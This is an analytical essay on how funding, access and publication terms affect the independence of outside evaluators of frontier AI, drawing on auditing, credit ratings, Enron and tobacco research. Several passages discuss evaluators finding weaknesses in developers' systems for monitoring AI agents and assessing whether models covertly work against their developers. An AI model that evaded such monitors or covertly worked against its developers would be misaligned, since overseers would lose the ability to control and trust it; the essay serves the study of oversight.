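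Lundh and colleagues also looked at whether each study's conclusions matched its results. The two matched less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This figure comes from only six papers, but it may be the most useful one for AI. It suggests that some authors reported their data and then described them too generously. Readers can catch this only if the report includes the detailed results as well as the summary.

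Sponsors were not randomly assigned to the studies in the review, a weakness that the Gujarat experiment does not share. Companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work. They may also compare a new drug with a weak alternative, or with a good one at the wrong dose. That would make the result misleading even if the researchers judged the evidence fairly. An AI developer could get the same effect by choosing which tests to pay for. The size of the distortion is also uncertain. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, reports that the 19 papers on whether sponsored studies found larger benefits were too inconsistent to combine.

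Still, the review weakens the argument that an examiner can take a developer's money as long as the report discloses it, because readers can then judge for themselves. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. If trained reviewers with a checklist cannot find the fault, an ordinary reader who knows the sponsor's name will not find it either. The reader has a reason to be wary, but cannot tell from the name how wary to be or which sentence to doubt. A reader who marks down every sponsored study equally will be unfair to the honest ones and too trusting of the worst. Disclosure is still useful, because nobody could carry out a review like this one if researchers hid their funding.

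### Bias without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that funding mostly biases auditors without any decision on their part to sell their opinions. Professionals often take the argument from funding as an insult because it seems to accuse them of making that decision. An auditor who would like the client's figures to be right accepts evidence for them more readily and looks harder for flaws in evidence against them. Each small concession makes the next one seem normal. The paper calls this gradual process "moral seduction".

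If payment biases auditors unconsciously, punishing fraud will not solve the problem, because people cannot refrain from something they do not know they are doing. Sincerely believing in their own objectivity would not help auditors much either. But the paper is theoretical and draws on psychology experiments. It explains how payment could bias an honest auditor but does not estimate how often this happens in real audits.

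This kind of bias can easily enter AI evaluations. Tests of frontier models often break for technical reasons, so it is sensible to rerun one that gives a surprising result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. An evaluator on good terms with the developer accepts a pass, but treats a failure as a possible bug, reruns the test and accepts the second result. The model's chance of passing is now 51% (30% plus 30% of the remaining 70%), though the evaluator has done nothing a colleague would call dishonest. The remedy in this case is to fix the rule for reruns in advance and apply it to passes as well as failures.

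### Reputation and the credit rating agencies

The most common defence of paid examiners is that they have a reputation to protect. Nobody would pay for a certificate from a firm known to pass everyone, so judging clients too favourably would make the firm's certificates worthless. LawAI summarises a similar argument from supporters of private AI verifiers, that competition disciplines verifiers and keeps their standards current.

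Concern for reputation best keeps an evaluator honest when mistakes come to light quickly, but whether it is enough depends on the sums involved. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that $25 million by 20 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator $5 million on average. If a flattering report has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure has to cost more than $100 million before flattery is more expensive than honesty. A small evaluator doesn't have that much to lose. If somebody else is likely to repeat the test, and the chance of exposure rises to 50%, the loss only has to exceed $10 million.

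Credit rating agencies depended on their reputations too. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and until the early 1970s investors paid for their ratings. Then the main agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. In a 2012 draft of their Gujarat paper, Duflo and colleagues say the credit rating market has the same conflict of interest as pollution audits. Before 2008, a bank with a new mortgage security to sell could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

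That figure alone does not show that payment was to blame. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many people whom issuers were not paying made the same mistake. The 1970s provide a better test, because Moody's started charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did, so for a while the two agencies rated the same bonds under different arrangements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors. After it switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase came in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was larger or the borrower was weaker.

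The Standard & Poor's case comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, since the main change was who paid. The agency may have changed in other ways around 1974, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. But its ratings still moved in its new customers' favour, despite the reputation it had built over decades.

Evaluators of frontier AI have few customers, and their bad judgements can take years to show, two features that also made reputation a weak check on the agencies. An evaluator that wrongly concludes a model cannot help with biological weapons may never discover the mistake, because most models that could help an attacker will not be used by a capable one.

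### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, a little over half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In Koivula and Tlaie's view, Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

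Andersen had little need for Enron's money. Its worldwide revenue was around $9 billion a year, and Enron supplied well under 1% of it, so a rule limiting any client to 10% or 15% of a firm's income would not have affected the arrangement. But the partner in charge of the Enron account, and many of his colleagues in Houston, depended on Enron for their standing in the firm. The people who write a report can therefore depend on a client even when their firm is financially secure.

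Andersen also had an internal firewall, which separated the people who earned fees from a client from the people who decided difficult questions about it. The firm's Professional Standards Group was supposed to give auditors expert rulings from outside the client team. One of its members, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. The firewall had some value, since Bass did object, but Andersen controlled it and could remove a reviewer when a client complained. A firewall is more convincing if someone outside the firm must approve a reviewer's removal, or at least be told about it.

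Before it collapsed, Enron had published the fees it paid its auditor, Andersen, but this disclosure did not prevent the audit failure. The damage to Andersen's reputation drove away most of its clients, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002, too late to protect the people who had relied on its audits.

One scandal cannot show how often fees corrupt an audit, and people remember this one because it went so badly. It also doesn't clearly count against audit fees, because much of the money came from other work. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but still let those companies pay for their audits. Legislators evidently thought the consulting was more dangerous than the audit fees.

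### How developers pay for evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluations of AI usually happen because a developer either agrees to one or commissions and pays for one. Under the American laws and bills that LawAI examines, developers would typically still choose and pay their examiners. LawAI favours compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

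The largest deal announced so far is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, describes an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its evaluators will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models act as their developers intend, and test the safeguards. They will also be able to watch models in training and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work.

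Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic therefore accepts at least part of the argument that funding influences judgement, but defends the arrangement on the grounds that nobody has set up a better system.

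Accenture shows why an evaluator's other business with a developer may be a bigger problem than the fee. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, which the announcement does not say, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that. But the two companies have much more business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that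 earlier in 2026 Accenture forecast that its business with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double within a year.

A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Paying Accenture's evaluators from a common pool would not change this. As with Andersen and Enron, the evaluator has a small stake in the examination and a larger one in its other business with the client. Accenture also uses Claude heavily, which gives it a reason to want the model to be safe, but this is a stronger reason to give honest warnings in private than to give damaging ones in public.

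More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times, they asked that embedded evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier developers, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it fails the other two.

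The arrangement has some safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that it is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that the company had already started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had planned to use its own funding, although critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The update still listed Accenture as an evaluator, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole can plausibly claim to be financially independent of Anthropic, but that claim is harder to make for its Claude business, which could not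 continue without Anthropic.

### Measuring the effect in AI

Writers who warn about funding in AI evaluation draw mostly on other industries. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron and research on financial auditors, and Stein and colleagues state that their case studies do not establish cause and effect. These sources give reasonable grounds for concern, but they do not show how much a developer's fee changes an AI evaluator's findings, and the 1.27 figure from drug studies cannot be assumed to apply to AI.

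The Gujarat experiment would be difficult to repeat with frontier developers, because it divided 473 plants between two systems and there are only a handful of these developers. A smaller experiment could study evaluators instead. Researchers could give several hundred qualified people the same set of borderline test results and ask whether the model had passed. A randomly chosen half would believe that the developer was paying for their work and might hire them again. The rest would believe that a public fund was paying them the same amount. Any consistent difference in their verdicts would be an effect of the funding, because nothing else would differ. The experiment might underestimate the effect, because the stakes would be lower than in a real evaluation.

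Anthropic's use of both Accenture and METR could also provide some evidence. If the two examined the same model on the same questions and published their findings, readers could see whether the paid evaluator was consistently more favourable. A comparison of one pair of evaluators would not be conclusive, since they also differ in expertise and methods. But a large gap would still suggest that funding had an influence, especially if the detailed results agreed and only the conclusions differed.

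## Access, publication and protection from retaliation

CNBC (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let its staff in and showed them internal records. A developer that pays an evaluator nothing may still control what the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts, which questions it may ask, what gets published and whether it is invited back.

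Publicly funded evaluators are in much the same position. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what they know about it and how much time they have. Evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them put questions to the model and read its answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which makes hidden abilities easier to find.

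Evaluators need enough time to detect rare dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 trials, an evaluator with time for 200 trials has about a 33% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 98% for 2,000 trials. A developer can therefore make a clean report much more likely, without editing it, by allowing three days for the evaluation instead of a month.

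It is harder to tell from any document whether a developer will invite an evaluator back after a critical report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence depends on whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A nonprofit that charges no fees could lose its access instead, and because there are so few frontier developers, losing access to one would remove a large part of what the nonprofit exists to study. Evaluators and companies interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a field with no uniform rules, in which the developers have most of the power.

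Developers can also retaliate through the courts. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as loss of access, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or cut off people who test in good faith.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, tried to set minimum terms for the relationship between evaluators and AI developers in a 2025 standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and helped write the standard, groups the requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information.

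AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Adan and colleagues explain that this means at least open-ended questioning of the model and ideally a view of its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. What counts as sufficient depends on the claim being tested, which is sensible but leaves room for argument about whether, for example, a week is enough. SecureBio addresses this by listing the versions of the model it could use and saying in its public report if its access was inadequate.

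SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment. To limit conflicts of interest, it discloses whether it took money, refuses any funding that depends on the results, and lets no developer control its work organisationally or financially.

Analytic autonomy means the evaluator decides the scope and methods of its work and how to present the results. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

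SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, but it lists this as an addition to AEF-1. An evaluator might therefore meet the standard while relying on the developer to publish the findings. None of the standard's five headings covers whether the developer invites the evaluator back, either. Evaluators can adopt rules for their own conduct, but they can't oblige a developer to work with them again. The standard could still give them more bargaining power, because a developer gains little by looking for a more compliant evaluator if every credible one refuses to work on terms weaker than the standard's.

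### Who designs a test and who can run it

AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has enough access to carry it out. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues proposed PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), a framework that addresses whether an evaluator can obtain that access on its own terms and keep it.

The framework divides power into design authority, which is control over what a test covers and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Some participants have only limited design authority because they contribute tasks or translations while others decide what counts as harm and which measures to use. Different organisations may hold the two kinds of authority, which gives four configurations.

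| Configuration | Who has design authority | Who has infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's AI safety institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Lelapa AI in South Africa |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU's AI Office |

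Adan and colleagues classed four of the twelve African projects they studied as extractive collaborations, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. They rated only two as highly independent: Sunbird AI, a speech recognition project in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, which tests how well models recognise sentiment in South African languages. Neither was expensive. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, which a foundation grant paid for, and SAfriSenti combined its universities' own hardware with rented computing and volunteer labour. A Barcelona team also used little hardware, a single consumer-grade graphics card, for an extractive study of fetal ultrasound. African hospitals supplied scans but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results, so the price of hardware cannot explain their limited role.

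In each of the three joint tests by government institutes, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's part grew from labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but the lead institute ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring in that last exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tool.

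Kenya may have agreed to this role for good reasons. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the three exercises either, and the published reports do not explain why. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that their main finding follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their evidence shows who had control more clearly than it shows how that control affected the results.

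The framework is also useful for understanding evaluators who work inside a frontier developer, though Adan and colleagues have not yet applied it to them. Such an evaluator may choose its own questions, but the developer owns the model, the computers and the building. Even a famous, well-funded evaluator in this position is an example of dependent innovation, as AfroBench is.

### Embedded assessments in 2026

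According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR did not set out to assess the whole company, and one person could not have done so in that time.

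METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI was narrower still, since it covered one incident. They published a detailed account of it, but they could not query the model, so they could not check the account by putting the model in the same situation again.

The same two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, accepted much tighter publication terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times described the terms in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the nonprofits released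 on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot was useful to OpenAI and probably made its systems safer, but it gave outsiders much less information. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Until then, an evaluator's name is a poor guide to how freely it could report, because the terms can differ greatly between two projects at the same company in the same summer.

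### The dispute over publication

Before embedded assessments, developers often reported outside testers' findings to the public themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has given some testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported the testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant.

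The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 also covered publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In the negotiations that followed, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said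 it did not want approval over full reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to influence the talks, but Anthropic's own reply concedes an important point. A right to approve reports would let Anthropic block them, and it would apply to the firms with the least experience of its systems and the most reason to want a second contract. OpenAI's reply describes a reasonable practice, but its agreement for the summer monitoring pilot did not follow that practice, because METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

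The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it could make a small evaluator more dependent on each developer, since it would need a separate team for each one.

### Redaction and suppression

Some secrecy is justified because a full report could help attackers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but may withhold hazardous details, such as test questions about biological weapons.

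Suppose evaluators find that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of action by AI agents. The developer can reasonably remove from the report the steps that produce the failure, as long as the report still states that the failure exists and how serious the evaluators think it is. If the developer removes the finding, or changes "serious" to "minor", it has suppressed the result, even if the original sentence also contained confidential information.

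A case is harder to judge when the developer leaves the evaluator's conclusion in the report but removes the evidence for it. The removal may be necessary, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. One clue is whether the developer publishes similar information when it is favorable. For example, a company that advertises how many dangerous actions its monitor catches cannot easily claim that the number it misses is a trade secret.

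Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. It helps to agree on the definition in advance, when neither side knows which findings will be embarrassing. The two sides will still disagree about some redactions, because information that would help a rival is often what a reader needs to judge a risk. An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests giving contested cases to an independent reviewer with security expertise and recording any material disagreement in the public report. This is better than letting the developer decide alone, but someone independent would also have to appoint the reviewer.

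### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators rely on a developer's employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company had objected to their dealings with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

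Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

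OpenAI rejected their explanation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also repeated its commitment to embedded assessors and said it was finalising their contracts.

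Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI gave no specifics, citing its usual practice of keeping employment matters private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation was part of the matter. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with a safety organisation.

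The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak, though he is a party to the dispute and his post does not show how common that fear was.

A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. It would also help if a developer that dismisses an evaluator's main contact had to tell the evaluator and justify the decision to a board committee. The decision would then not be purely internal, which would also have helped when Andersen removed Carl Bass.

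### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their main terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
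| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run, with access to samples of its records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

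OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro. These include source code, training data and unreleased models, so assessors could do much more than query a finished product. Goodfire's role is closer to that of a technical contractor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

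A developer can grant deep access and still keep considerable control, as OpenAI's terms with Apollo show. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo may talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Any follow-up about confidential information has to go through OpenAI.

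After the October dismissals, authorisation has the advantage that employees on the list know the company has approved the conversation, but it also lets OpenAI choose the witnesses. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from them, and Apollo may explain the effect of the redactions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot, although readers may not be able to check Apollo's reasoning.

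The agreements may not give assessors the employee-like access that Altman promised. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. Under the Apollo agreement, the parties instead settle the claims, models and periods in advance, so assessors may be unable to pursue a surprising discovery outside those limits. The blogger thezvi points out that assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Balesni wrote that, in his last week, he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

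OpenAI's decision to sign with METR again is some evidence against the fear of retaliation. Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, whose August report had exposed the scale of the Hugging Face incident. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

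## Associations run and funded by the developers

OpenAI negotiated its November agreements with one evaluator at a time, which gave it a strong bargaining position. An examiner that worked for the whole industry would depend less on any one company. But developers would probably own and run such a body, as they do their existing association, and together they might be able to control it even if no single company could.

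### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, calling it "a new industry body" (announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At the launch, the founders said they would settle the forum's charter, governance and funding themselves (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*).

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the section of the US tax code that covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations are non-profit but not charities, and are legally expected to promote a business interest their members share. Many of them lobby, but the Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not. The page also says that fees from member firms fund the Forum and that representatives of those firms sit on the board overseeing its executive director. It gives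 no figures for the fees.

The Frontier Model Forum seems to have moved away from its plans to involve outsiders. In 2024 it listed advancing "independent research" among its aims and said that a global advisory board of people from academia and civil society would inform its work. By 2026 the aim was to advance "the science" of safety and security, and the description of its governance no longer mentioned an advisory board. The new wording may not mean much, and the Forum may well consult outsiders informally, but the structure it describes gives them no formal say.

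The Forum's strongest evidence that it supports independent work is the AI Safety Fund, announced in October 2023. The four founding companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, contributed more than $10 million for outside researchers to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first, advised by a committee of independent experts and company staff. Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over, so the fund no longer has an administrator outside the developers' association. The fund is also small. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend about a hundred times as much on evaluation capacity over five years.

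The Forum describes itself as "industry-supported" and does not claim to be an independent overseer. Its three mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, advance the science, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. None of these involves inspecting members or ruling on their conduct, so it would be unfair to call the Forum a failed watchdog. For the same reason, membership is not evidence to a legislator or customer that anyone has checked the company.

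### The case against counting it as oversight

An association like this arguably cannot provide independent oversight because its members fund it and can leave. They also govern it, so they can replace its director or change its programme, and they share an interest in light obligations and in a public that trusts AI.

The first two are beyond dispute in the Forum's case. The third needs a small qualification, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* (2024) required a company to promise at least three years of financial support. The company also had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. These are real conditions, but existing members presumably decide whether an applicant meets them, and the criteria do not cover members that later stop meeting them.

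The fourth is disputed. A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments suggests how a shared interest might influence an association's recommendations. The report is knowledgeable and often candid, noting for example that repeating a developer's tests often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran them. But it recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", treats it as a complement to internal work, and lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. Charnock and colleagues, writing from outside the industry, would give developers much less discretion.

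The report also uses "third-party" loosely. One of the three functions it describes is "supplementation", in which outside specialists help a developer carry out internal assessments. If they work under the developer's control, this would be a first-party check in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. None of this shows bad faith. Developers writing about how outsiders should examine them will naturally find the current arrangements reasonable, and nobody on the board has a reason to object.

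### Pooling and the 15% threshold

A common reply is that pooling money dilutes each company's influence. Suppose five developers each pay $3 million toward an oversight body's $20 million budget, and a foundation pays the other $5 million. Each developer supplies 15% of the budget, so the body could lose any one of them and keep operating.

Accountants use that 15% figure as a threshold. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code that many countries adopt or adapt for their auditors. It requires safeguards when a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row. The firm must tell the client's board or other governing body, and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before signing it. After five such years, the firm must normally resign. The threshold for other clients is 30%.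 Each developer in the example pays exactly 15%, so none exceeds even the stricter limit.

Together, however, the developers supply $15 million of the body's $20 million budget, or 75%. Dividing the same total among more members would not reduce that share. Fifteen developers paying $1 million each would contribute only 5% apiece, but still 75% combined. The body would need a budget of $100 million, with $85 million from other sources, to bring the developers' combined share down to 15% without cutting what they pay.

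Whether the combined share matters depends on what the body is deciding. An audit firm with seven clients judges each client's accounts separately, and the other six have no stake in the result, so it makes sense for the code to consider each client's fees separately. For a listed client, however, the code also counts fees from the parent company and subsidiaries, because companies in the same group are likely to want the same thing. Five rival developers are not a corporate group, but on some questions they are also likely to want the same thing.

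Pooling helps when the body has to decide whether one developer's model is safe, because that developer provides 15% of the budget and the other four may be indifferent. But when the body has to decide how much testing every developer must do before a release, all five may want the same answer, and 75% of the budget comes from companies that would bear the cost. Pooling doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse, since a shared board gives the members a regular place to agree on what they want.

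Money can be pooled without giving members control. The Gujarat experiment used a common pool, but the plants had no board where they could complain about a strict auditor.

### Would rivals welcome scrutiny of one another?

The counter-argument is that developers are competitors who rarely agree for long, so they might want a strict examiner. If the examiner finds a serious flaw in one company's model, the other members may gain its customers. A company that spends heavily on safety would also like its rivals to have to spend as much. Members might distrust an examiner that seemed to favour a rival.

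Suppose an association has five members, and each receives one critical report a year that costs it $40 million in sales. Half of those sales go to the other four members, who gain $5 million each, and the other half disappear because some customers decide to do without AI. Each member then loses $40 million a year from its own report and gains $20 million from reports about its rivals, so all five would vote for gentler reports. Even if every lost customer went to a rival, the members would only break even on average.

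So rivalry can make individual members want a strict examiner, especially those that expect to come out well, but it gives the membership as a whole no reason to pay for one. The most plausible reason for the whole membership to pay is fear of a shared disaster. Suppose an accident at any member would cost every member $1 billion, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry, and strict reports would cut the yearly chance of such an accident by three percentage points. That reduction is worth $30 million a year to each member, which outweighs the $20 million loss in the first version of the example, so all five would be better off with a strict examiner.

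Real developers would not agree on these numbers, and a company racing to release a model might give little weight to a disaster that could come in five years or never. Members of two industries had to make a similar calculation, with opposite results.

### The tobacco companies' research council

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the leading American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to jointly fund research into smoking and health, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The resulting committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over the next four decades.

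Many of the scientists who took the council's money were honest and competent. Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees and reported in 1991 that nearly all of them believed smoking causes serious, often fatal, disease. Their work could still help the companies, because the council mostly paid for basic research on disease, little of which tested whether cigarettes were to blame, and the companies pointed to the programme as evidence that the question was still open. Company lawyers also chose a set of "special projects" that did not go through the scientific board. The council closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with the states, and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it as part of a long-running fraud on the public.

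The tobacco companies competed fiercely, and in the 1950s they advertised their filters against one another's. But proof that smoking kills would have hurt all of them, so on that question they had no conflicting interests for an honest examiner to use. The case also shows that reviewing grantees one at a time can miss the funders' influence. Every grantee might have been independent, with full freedom to publish, and the council would still have served the companies that funded it through its choice of what to study.

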